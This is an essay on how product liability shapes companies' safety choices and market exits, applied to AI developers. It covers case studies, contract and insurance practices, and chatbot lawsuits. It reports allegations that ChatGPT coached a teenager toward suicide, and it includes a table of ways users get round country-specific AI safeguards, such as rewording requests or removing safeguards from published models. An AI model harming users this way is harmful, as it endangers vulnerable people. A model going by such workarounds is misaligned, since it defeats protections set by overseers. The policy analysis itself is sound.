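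Galasso and Luo (2021), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that manufacturers responded with safer designs. The 2019 version of the paper reports that patents for controlling or reducing radiation rose by about 110% relative to other patents for the same kinds of machine. Some of the new features were simple, such as a warning when the dose passed a set limit. Manufacturers also revived a method of building images that they had shelved in the 1970s because it needed too much computing power. It could cut the dose by up to 90%, though at first the images took longer to produce and looked unfamiliar to radiologists.

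Liability law did not change in this case, and regulators found that the manufacturers had broken no rules. Liability had at most an indirect effect, by giving hospitals and doctors another reason to want safer machines. Hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners, and doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans than the trend for other types of scan would predict. The study therefore shows how companies respond when customers will pay for safety, and is only indirect evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

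General Electric and Siemens, the two largest manufacturers, had good reasons to stay in the market. Scanners were an important business for them, and they could make the machines much safer at a reasonable cost. DuPont, by contrast, earned almost nothing from implants and could not have fixed Vitek's design.

Withdrawal also seems to be the less common response. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability was associated with more research or more patents on average. Lawsuits can still keep finished products off the market. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that leading medical device companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where plaintiffs were suing, but did not slow their patenting. Other device categories were unaffected.

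### Small aircraft

Small planes last for decades, so by the early 1990s an American manufacturer could be sued over a crash in one it had sold in the 1940s. Annual sales of new general aviation aircraft (civil planes that airlines don't operate) fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Piper went bankrupt, and Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes but kept making business jets.

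Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, concluded that manufacturers' withdrawal from the market made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which Nelson and Drews estimate cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly planes built at home from kits or plans, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews may attribute too much of the fall in sales to liability, since there was also a recession in the early 1980s and used planes were plentiful, but it is clear enough how withdrawal increased the risk.

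In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Each newly installed part had its own 18-year period. About two-thirds of the fleet was already old enough, so most owners immediately lost the right to sue the manufacturer. Cessna and Piper soon resumed production.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how owners and pilots responded. Nobody could redesign a plane built 18 years earlier, so any change in its accident rate at that age had to come from how people used and maintained it. The end of liability reduced the chance of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

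Their explanation is moral hazard, which means people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Once owners could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, they retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 version found a clear fall only in minor accidents, while the published version also found fewer serious accidents of the kind that pilots can prevent. The 2008 result fits the objection that people who could die in a crash should not need a financial reason to be careful. As a check, the 2008 version also tested 1987 as a false start date for the law and found no fall in accidents. Its narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 found a drop of about 15% that was not statistically significant.

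Because the 1994 Act kept manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, the result shows only what happens when they stop being liable for products they can no longer change. It does not show that they would design new planes as carefully without any liability. Pilots also have training, regular inspections and detailed safety information, whereas a patient can do very little to make a pacemaker safer, and a chatbot user often can't tell which answers are dangerous.

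Aircraft makers that left the market still faced claims over aircraft they had already sold, as Johnson & Johnson did over its talc. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can prevent further injuries by switching it off. But if it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off other people's copies and, like Cessna, could face claims over injuries that happen after it stops supplying the product.

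### Weedkiller for gardens

The German company Bayer left only one part of the strict market. In 2018 it bought Monsanto, the American maker of the glyphosate-based weedkiller Roundup. Thousands of Americans claimed that Roundup had given them cancer. Whitlock, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, reported that people who had used it at home brought about 90% of the lawsuits.

In July 2021 Bayer announced that it would replace glyphosate in its American home and garden products from 2023. It continued to sell glyphosate to American farmers and professional users, and the change did not affect Roundup in other countries. Bayer's *Managing the Roundup™ Litigation* states that the company acted "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns." A company defending lawsuits would be unlikely to say otherwise, but Bayer's choice of which products to change supports the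 claim, because a company worried about glyphosate itself would have had more reason to protect farm workers, who may handle much larger quantities.

Farmers buy most of the glyphosate sold in the United States, so Bayer could avoid most new claims while keeping most of its sales. Companies that withhold individual AI features from the EU make a similar choice, giving up part of a market and keeping the rest.

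American lawsuits led Bayer to replace glyphosate in weedkillers for gardeners, but the change did not clearly make gardeners safer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but American and EU regulators have not found that it causes cancer, and the EU renewed its approval in 2023. Some of the replacement products contain diquat, a weedkiller that the EU stopped approving in 2018 because of the risk to people nearby.

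*Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'* (Feeley and Wind, 2026) reports that the Roundup lawsuits had cost Bayer more than $10 billion by June 2026. That month the US Supreme Court ruled that users can't sue over a missing cancer warning that federal regulators had considered unnecessary. Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* reported that the ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement. If Bayer brought glyphosate back to American garden products now that the legal risk is lower, that would be good evidence that it left because of liability.

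### When an AI company would leave

A supplier is most likely to leave when the risky use earns it little compared with the possible claims and it can drop that use without harming its main business. DuPont is the clearest example. Insurance can keep a supplier in the market, but an insurer needs to estimate how often accidents will happen and what they will cost. That was hard to do after Vitek's bankruptcy, because nobody knew which implant might fail next.

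A large AI developer is unlikely to withdraw its main chatbot from the United States, even though American juries can award very large sums. Like General Electric with its scanners, the developer earns too much there to leave, and it can reduce many of the risks by changing the product. Withdrawing from a small country with high liability would cost it much less.

The same developer looks more like DuPont when it sells access to its model to other businesses. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from a start-up whose app helps people manage their medication. If the app injures patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will look for a company that can pay. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a legal bill like DuPont's would cost the developer an average of $40,000 a year, before any damages. After paying for computing and staff, it would probably lose money on this customer.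 Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers may withdraw over such risks, because many of the companies that build on their products are small and the possible harm is hard to predict.

The developer could then forbid medical apps from using its model in the strict country and keep selling everything else there. Patients would be safer if the start-up closed and they asked a pharmacist instead, but they might be less safe if the start-up switched to a weaker model from a company with no assets worth suing for, much as foreign implant makers turned to polymer suppliers with little to lose in American courts.

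A small component supplier, such as a ten-person company that sells speech recognition software to toy makers, has no larger business to fall back on, so leaving a big market could mean closing down. Its few assets make it a poor target for lawyers, but it could not survive a long case even if it won. If its customers require insurance and no insurer will sell it a policy, it has to leave the market however safe its software is. The EU's new product liability directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover damages from a small company that supplied defective software, but injured people can still sue that company directly.

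Developers might ask for a law like the 1998 Act to protect them when other businesses build on their models. The case for such a law is weaker than it was for DuPont, which sold the same polymer to many industries and could not know how each implant maker would use it. An AI developer trains the model, can test how it answers medical questions, and can often correct it after release. Exempting the developer would keep models available to start-ups, but it would also remove liability from the company best able to fix the model.

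## How firms limit what they can be made to pay

A developer can also stay in a market with strict rules, leave its product unchanged, and limit how much injured people can collect. It can put the risky business into a company with few assets, hire small outside firms to do it, pass the cost to customers by contract, or give the model away. If the claims still exceed what it owns, it can go bankrupt.

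### Why firms with little to lose take less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm. Nobody can collect more than $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how that person behaves. This makes people and firms too willing to take up dangerous activities. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The company would also spend too little on running the plant safely.

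Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its average costs minimises x + p(x)y instead. If y is smaller than L, the firm takes too little care, and if y is small enough it takes none.

Shavell finds that limited assets weaken a firm's incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the court expects owes nothing, so it may take that care even if its assets would not cover the harm. Under strict liability, the same care would only make a payment less likely.

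*On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that whether negligence or strict liability produces more care depends on what care consists of. Shavell treats care as effort, but if care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it. One reason is that a firm bankrupted by an accident loses whatever it has left, so money it spent on safety beforehand reduces what victims can take. AI developers spend their safety money mostly on salaries and computing, so this result weakens Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence is the better rule for developers that could cause more harm than they can pay for.

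### Putting the risk into a subsidiary

A company that owns another normally risks only the money it has put in, so if the subsidiary can't pay its victims, they usually can't claim the rest from the parent. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, a study of 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups found the dirtiest work concentrated in subsidiaries. That pattern alone doesn't show why, since companies also have subsidiaries for tax reasons or because they bought a competitor.

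*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides better evidence that protecting parent companies from liability changes behaviour. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, some federal appeal courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Others required more direct involvement. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

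The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others. Akey and Appel used reports to the federal environmental regulator covering plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different court districts. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the districts where the law had changed released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the plants they were compared with.

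The plants did not noticeably increase output or hiring. They cut their use of cleaner production methods, such as modified equipment, by 15 to 17%. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where a parent's protection from liability matters most. Plants report their own releases, and much of the waste goes to landfill, so the study does not show how many people the extra pollution harmed. But it is good evidence that a parent can vary safety between plants according to what local courts could make it pay.

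An AI company would find this harder to copy. Under the EU's new product liability directive, anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it counts as its manufacturer. A parent that trains a model and lets a thinly funded subsidiary sell it as a chatbot therefore remains liable for defects in the model. To avoid that liability, the parent would have to move development into the subsidiary, along with enough engineers and computers to make the subsidiary worth suing. It could try to keep the computers and patents in a separate company that rents them to the subsidiary, but a court might disregard that arrangement.

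The parent company can also be liable for its own carelessness. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers continue a claim in England against the British parent of a copper mine, because the parent had arguably taken on responsibility for how the mine was run. At most AI companies, one group of researchers decides how to test every model, so victims should find it easier to connect the parent to the harm than in a conglomerate with many separate factories.

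### Leaving the risk to small companies

Instead of owning a subsidiary with few assets, a company can hire a contractor with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in industries where workers might fall ill decades after exposure to a dangerous substance. The delay gives a small company time to distribute its profits and close before anyone sues. They analysed how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period in which courts became more willing to compensate such illnesses. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20%.

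There are reasons to doubt such a large effect. The United States also created its workplace safety and environmental regulators in 1970, and small firms may have grown in hazardous industries because inspectors paid them less attention. A later study of American pollution laws, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases overall, despite anything small firms did to avoid paying.

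The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 exposed shipowners to much higher liability, which gave oil companies an obvious chance to use contractors instead of shipping oil themselves. Shipping companies and President George H. W. Bush warned that responsible operators would be replaced by small ones with few assets. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite. The largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990, and their share stayed above 60% until at least 1996. In Britain, where the law had not changed, the large companies' shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

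In Brooks's example, an oil company can ship its own oil carefully and expect a profit of 79. If it instead hires a contractor that can pay only half the cost of a spill, the contractor will take less care, but the two companies together can expect a profit of 86 because victims bear part of the loss. Courts might, however, make the oil company pay what the contractor can't. If the chance of that is q, the expected joint profit falls to 86 − 10q, so hiring the contractor is more profitable only if q is below 70%. If the damage from a spill doubles, that limit falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore make a company less willing to hire a contractor that can't cover the full damage, because the contractor's carelessness might cost the company more.

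Part of Brooks's evidence is puzzling. The large companies' share more than doubled in 1990, although the Act became law only in August of that year and their share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1993. They may have acted early and operated ships that others owned, but some of the jump could also come from how companies recorded each ship's operator.

Companies that kept the work in the group could still limit their liability. After 1990, many large companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unfamiliar names, which Brooks counts as part of the large companies. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Exxon renamed its shipping company SeaRiver and gave the Act as one reason, but denied that it was trying to avoid liability.

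AI developers rely on small companies much as oil companies relied on independent tankers. Suppose a start-up builds a therapy app on a large developer's model, the app injures users, and the start-up has no money. In Brooks's terms, q is high in the EU if the model itself was defective, because the directive treats the model as a component and lets victims claim the full amount from either company. In the United States, a component supplier is generally liable only if its component was defective or it substantially helped design the finished product, and courts have not settled how this rule applies to AI models. A developer therefore faces less liability risk from a careless American start-up than from a careless European one, and has less reason to check what the American start-up is doing.

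### Passing losses on by contract

Developers' standard terms can shift losses to deployers, the businesses that use their models. A cap limits what the developer owes the deployer, and an indemnity makes the deployer reimburse the developer for claims by other people. OpenAI's published business terms, for instance, have included a general cap equal to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and an indemnity for claims over applications the customer builds.

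In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, but the same contract terms can cover physical injuries.

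The EU directive protects victims, but not deployers, from these contracts. Article 15 of Directive 2024/2853 invalidates terms that limit or exclude liability "in relation to the injured person". Article 14 lets a company that has compensated the victim seek a contribution from others that are liable, but leaves the details to national law. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to waive this right against a small software supplier, but does not address whether a large AI developer can obtain the same waiver. Article 14's reference to national law suggests that the directive does not forbid it, although a deployer's lawyers could argue that the specific permission for small suppliers implies a ban for large ones.

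Suppose a Spanish health insurer pays a developer €30,000 a year for a model and offers it to patients as its own chatbot. A defect in the model injures a patient, who wins €200,000 from the insurer. If the cap is valid, the insurer can recover only €30,000 from the developer. If the patient sues the developer instead, an indemnity could let the developer recover the whole €200,000 from the insurer. The patient receives the same amount either way, but the developer, which is best able to fix the model, pays little or nothing.

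Countries differ in how far they let firms use contract terms to limit their liability or shift it to others. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses. English law forbids a business to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but courts have allowed a business to make another business bear the cost. Many standard terms must also be reasonable under English law, though this requirement doesn't always apply to international contracts. A developer may also choose another country's law to govern the contract.

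Contracts like these don't necessarily make AI less safe. A deployer that expects to bear the losses has a reason to pay more for a safer model, provided it can tell which model is safer and has a choice of suppliers. Large customers can also bargain. Since 2023, several leading developers have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, because customers were worried about being sued. A hospital chain may be able to get similar protection against injury claims, but a five-person start-up probably can't. The start-up's own promise to indemnify the developer is worth little, because the start-up couldn't reimburse a large award.

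### Publishing the model

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, may also avoid some liability. It often has no contract with the model's users and no record of what they did with it. Ramakrishnan's point about untraceable copies applies too, since victims can't sue the developer if they can't show whose model caused the harm.

The law may also treat published models more leniently. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that US product liability may not fully cover. In the EU, a company could try to use the exemption for non-commercial open-source software by giving a model to a non-profit foundation with little money, which would then publish it. But if the company paid for the training and expected to profit from the release, a court might well decide the activity was commercial.

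Even a commercial developer may reduce its later duties by publishing its model. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for missing safety updates only while it can supply them. The developer of a published model can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies the result also counts as a manufacturer. If a small company removes a published model's safeguards and sells it as a companion app, the original developer can argue that the small company created the defect.

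The victim would answer that the developer knew how easily people could remove the safeguards and should have designed the model differently or kept it private. That argument is stronger if removal takes an afternoon than if it takes months of expert work.

Liability is unlikely to be the main reason companies publish models. Publishing attracts engineers, encourages other businesses to build compatible products and puts pressure on competitors' prices. Comparing the models a company publishes with those it keeps private would give better evidence of whether it is avoiding liability. A developer that published its most dangerous models and kept the safe ones on its own computers would look as if it were doing so. A preference for publishing older or smaller models would have more ordinary explanations.

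### Bankruptcy and losses too large to pay

If these arrangements fail, a company can still go bankrupt. Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, did so in October 2026. American bankruptcy normally halts claims while the court works out how much each creditor will receive. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre or its chips, are usually paid from those assets before accident victims. Akey and Appel mention three companies from which the US government sought $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion for toxic sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it sought.

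Rich companies find it harder to use bankruptcy this way. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to settle its talc lawsuits through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary created for the purpose, and courts rejected every attempt, the last in 2025. The first failed because the parent had promised the subsidiary so much money that the subsidiary was not in financial distress.

The best evidence on whether the prospect of bankruptcy makes firms careless comes from Texas. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every oil and gas driller to provide a bond or similar guarantee to help pay for environmental damage if the driller could not. The requirement took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower (2019) used this timing to measure how drillers responded, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

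Many small companies left the industry when the rule took effect. In Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the share of the smallest fifth of drillers that quit in a year rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Companies leaving the industry also abandoned fewer unplugged wells, which can leak into groundwater. The number fell from about 16 a month to about three.

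Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% after allowing for changes in neighbouring Louisiana. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he could not tell whether small drillers caused that fall. Violations can be matched to companies, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that they fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones.

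Some of the improvement came from drillers taking more care, and some from the worst ones leaving, with larger companies taking over most of their production. Both suggest that small drillers had been taking risks because they did not expect to pay for the damage. The law reduced pollution without increasing the compensation owed for it.

Bonds of this kind work for abandoned wells because engineers know roughly what it costs to plug one. The damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed the combined assets of every developer and insurer. Much of an AI company's value lies in expected profits, and that value could disappear after a disaster, when victims would be seeking compensation. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably ones that don't use public money.

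### What insurers will cover

Insurance can cover damages that a firm lacks the assets to pay, but the fewer assets a firm has, the less reason it has to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. A start-up with few assets may reasonably decide that insurance is not worth the money unless a customer demands it.

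In the same model, insurance makes a firm more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions it takes and charge accordingly. Otherwise, the firm may become less careful because it knows that someone else will pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion about laws that require firms to insure. Insurers can fairly easily verify whether a chatbot has an age check, but they will find it harder to judge whether engineers took a worrying test result seriously. A model may also change several times during a one-year policy.

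Many insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to approve policy terms excluding AI-related claims, though AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusion. One Berkley exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general business liability policies. These clauses matter most to businesses that deploy AI, such as a clinic that assumes its ordinary policy covers the chatbot on its website.

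Insurers are more worried about many losses at once than about one large loss. If a faulty update made a widely used model give dangerous advice, thousands of insured businesses could claim in the same week. Fire insurers can spread their risk across many towns, but insurers can't spread AI risk that way if their customers all use the same model. Large developers have also struggled to get enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims.

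Other insurers have started selling specialised policies, some of which come with safety checks. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI system before covering losses from its errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has linked insurance for AI agents to a published standard that requires outside audits and regular testing. Cyber insurance is an encouraging precedent, because insurers began requiring stronger login security after ransomware losses rose around 2020.

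So far this shows only that some insurers ask for precautions. It doesn't show that the precautions prevent injuries, because the companies that volunteer for an audit may already be the careful ones. A fair test would compare incidents at similar companies before and after their insurers introduced such requirements, as Boomhower did with drillers. The specialised policies are also mainly for businesses that use AI or sell products built on it, so they put little pressure on the few companies that train the most powerful models.

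### Whether strict countries lose the most

A limit on what a company can pay matters most where awards are large. Suppose a developer sells through a subsidiary with $5 million, and victims can't collect from the parent company. A Spanish user awarded €200,000 would still collect all of it, while plaintiffs awarded $243 million, as in a verdict against Tesla, would collect about 2%. Limiting assets therefore reduces the effect of large American jury awards more than that of European rules that make ordinary injuries easier to prove, at least until many Europeans claim together.

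Limited assets also make strict and lenient markets look more alike to the developer. In the two-market example, a firm with only 300 to lose faces payments of 300 and 200 instead of 1,000 and 200, so it has less reason either to make a safer version for the strict market or to leave it. A solvent competitor still faces the full 1,000. If many companies were in this position, the strict market could lose its more responsible suppliers and keep the less responsible ones.

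The best-known independent shipping companies, however, stayed in the American tanker trade after 1990, and Brooks argues that oil companies avoided weak contractors because they feared having to pay for the damage they caused. Some states, including Florida, had made the owner of the oil liable as well as the owner of the ship. The EU directive similarly makes component manufacturers and importers liable. Countries with strict rules can therefore protect them by making several companies liable for the same injury, as long as at least one can pay.

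Contract terms have a less predictable effect. American courts often enforce clauses that limit what users can claim, whereas the EU directive invalidates them, so these clauses protect developers more in the United States. Between businesses, a cap or an indemnity saves a developer the most where claims are largest, if national law allows it and the other business can pay.

These methods probably make little difference to ordinary injury claims against the largest developers, which have valuable brands, revenue that courts can reach and enough money to pay even a very large American verdict. The methods matter more for small companies that build on other firms' models, and for disasters that would bankrupt any developer. In those cases, a country's demanding liability rule may give the company little reason to take more care than it would elsewhere.

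## What AI developers change everywhere and what they vary by country

The largest AI developers can pay ordinary injury claims, so where liability rules are strict, they have to decide which precautions to take and whether to take them in other countries too. They can take precautions at every stage, from choosing training data to deciding whether to switch on a feature in a particular country. The later the stage, the cheaper it usually is to vary precautions by country.

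### Which safety measures can stop at a border

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "fork" for the point where two versions of a product separate. Tesla made a late, cheap fork after Europe revised its driver-assistance rules in 2018. It restricted Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

The table below applies this idea to nine safety measures. Developers rarely publish what it would cost to vary them, so the costs in the table are estimates based on how each measure works. A virtual private network (VPN) is a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

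| Measure | Cost of treating one country differently | How people could get round the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Very high, because the developer must train a second model | Use a VPN, or download the less filtered model if the developer publishes it |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Moderate, because the developer must retrain the last stage and maintain two models | Use a VPN, or reword the request until the model answers |
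| Testing before release | Leaving a country out saves almost nothing | Use a VPN to reach a country where the model comes out earlier |
| Protecting the weights from theft | High, because each data centre needs its own security rules | Steal the model from the least secure site |
| Filters that check questions and answers | Low | Use a VPN, or an app that a foreign company builds on the model |
| Age checks | Low to switch on, plus a cost for each check | Give a false birth date, borrow an adult's identity document or use a VPN |
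| Limits on what an agent may do | Low | Run the agent from a foreign account |
| Monitoring for misuse | Low for software, higher where staff review conversations | Switch to a published model that nobody monitors |
| Availability of a feature | Very low | Use a VPN or a foreign account |

Testing is hard to vary by country because the results apply wherever the developer sells the same model. A company that has tested a chatbot's medical answers for Spain gains nothing by ignoring the results in Texas, though it could start selling in Texas before the tests finish. Security for the model's weights is even harder to vary, since a thief can copy them from one poorly guarded data centre and use the model anywhere.

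Developers can easily vary filters and limits on agents by country, but these protect a country's users better than they protect everyone else there. If the Paris version of an agent refuses to probe other companies' computers and the Houston version agrees, someone in Houston can still use the Houston version to attack a hospital in Paris.

Some evidence from Italy suggests that users can get round a national restriction quickly. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks also rose. But those programmers knew they had lost access, whereas a patient in Houston who gets a dangerous medication schedule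 doesn't know that the chatbot would have refused in Paris, and so has no reason to disguise their location.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU regulators to accept a good-faith check of each customer's location, such as looking at their internet address. Such a check protects a developer less under strict liability, though it might help them use the foreseeability exception in Rome II.

### A prediction from 2022

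In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted a Brussels effect for parts of the EU's planned AI Act. They thought large American companies would probably also follow the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and hiring software, outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung were less confident about the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Developers can easily limit that notice to EU users, so the two expected it to spread only if users elsewhere valued it or leaving it out looked dishonest.

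Siegmann and Anderljung declined to make a firm prediction about liability. Researchers had struggled to show that companies change their decisions in response to it, and they found no evidence on whether the old EU product liability directive had affected products elsewhere. They also warned that a company that trains general-purpose models may be too far from the final user to reduce the risk cheaply. It might instead buy insurance, raise prices or pass the cost on by contract.

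The main prediction has not yet had a fair test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that later amendments weakened the AI Act and delayed a core part of it. The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The largest developers apply published safety frameworks to their models worldwide, but Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first ones in 2023, before the Act became law.

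Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely, because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter legislation than the EU. They may have been right about legislation, but some of the clearest worldwide changes to chatbots since then followed lawsuits that families brought in the United States under ordinary state law.

### Protecting minors after American lawsuits

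On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI promised improvements the same day, and by 2 September it was sending sensitive conversations to a model with stricter safeguards, according to Belanger (2025) in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. It also announced parental controls that day (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*).

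OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September to all ChatGPT users, not only Americans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), ChatGPT reduces violent and sexual content once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Parents can also set hours when the teenager can't use it. If the system detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parents. Extending these controls to other countries costs more than extending a simple filter, because more users mean more cases for staff to review.

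OpenAI then added a system that estimates a user's age from their behaviour, such as the times of day they use ChatGPT. The rollout began on 20 January 2026, but OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) said the EU would get the system some weeks later "to account for regional requirements." European privacy law and the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, cover such checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The EU's rules therefore seem to have delayed a protection for European teenagers that American lawsuits may have encouraged.

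How adults must prove their age also varies. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that users may have to supply a selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. In most cases, adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can keep using ChatGPT with the extra protections. But some places require verification by law, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that users in Italy who miss the deadline can lose access to their accounts.

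Character.AI made a more drastic change. On 29 October 2025, after several families had accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to both the lawsuits and regulatory pressure. The ban also applied outside the United States. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says it took effect on 25 November 2025.

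The timing suggests that lawsuits contributed to these changes, but both companies had other reasons to act. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry into several chatbot companies, including these two. OpenAI also wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have obstructed that, had written to the company about child safety early that month. In its announcement of the parental controls, OpenAI credits those two officials with helping to shape its approach and doesn't mention the Raines. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* points to a commercial motive too, since OpenAI planned to allow adults more sexual content and first needed to identify minors.

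Character.AI's ban came a day after two US senators introduced a bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots, and less than a week after eSafety demanded information from the company about protecting children. So American liability alone can't explain the change, even in Australia.

Both companies could have confined these measures to American accounts at little cost, and OpenAI already varies its age checks by country, so the cost of maintaining two versions does not explain why the measures applied worldwide. Parental controls may apply everywhere simply because offering them elsewhere costs little and pleases parents. Character.AI's ban must have lost it users in every country, so the company probably saw a legal or reputational risk outside the United States too. A foreign family can also try to sue a Californian company in California, as the Canadian mother and the Chinese parents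 have done with OpenAI. A developer based there may therefore face American liability for harm to users in countries whose own courts would award very little.

The number of injuries these changes prevented is harder to estimate. The parental controls work only if a family links its accounts, and a teenager can open another account or use a different chatbot. Character.AI's ban removes more of the risk for those who obey it, but some teenagers will lie about their age or move to a smaller companion app whose developer has not yet been sued. Comparing serious incidents across several chatbots before and after each change would be more informative than counting the new safeguards.

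### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, even after banning teenagers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive also cited legal, regulatory and operational problems.

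Liability was therefore one cause among several. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports significant revenue struggles. A bankrupt company may prefer to blame lawyers rather than a weak business, but lenders and investors take possible verdicts into account long before a jury reaches one. The company's accounts could help separate the causes by showing how much it spent on legal defence and settlements and how much it lost running the service.

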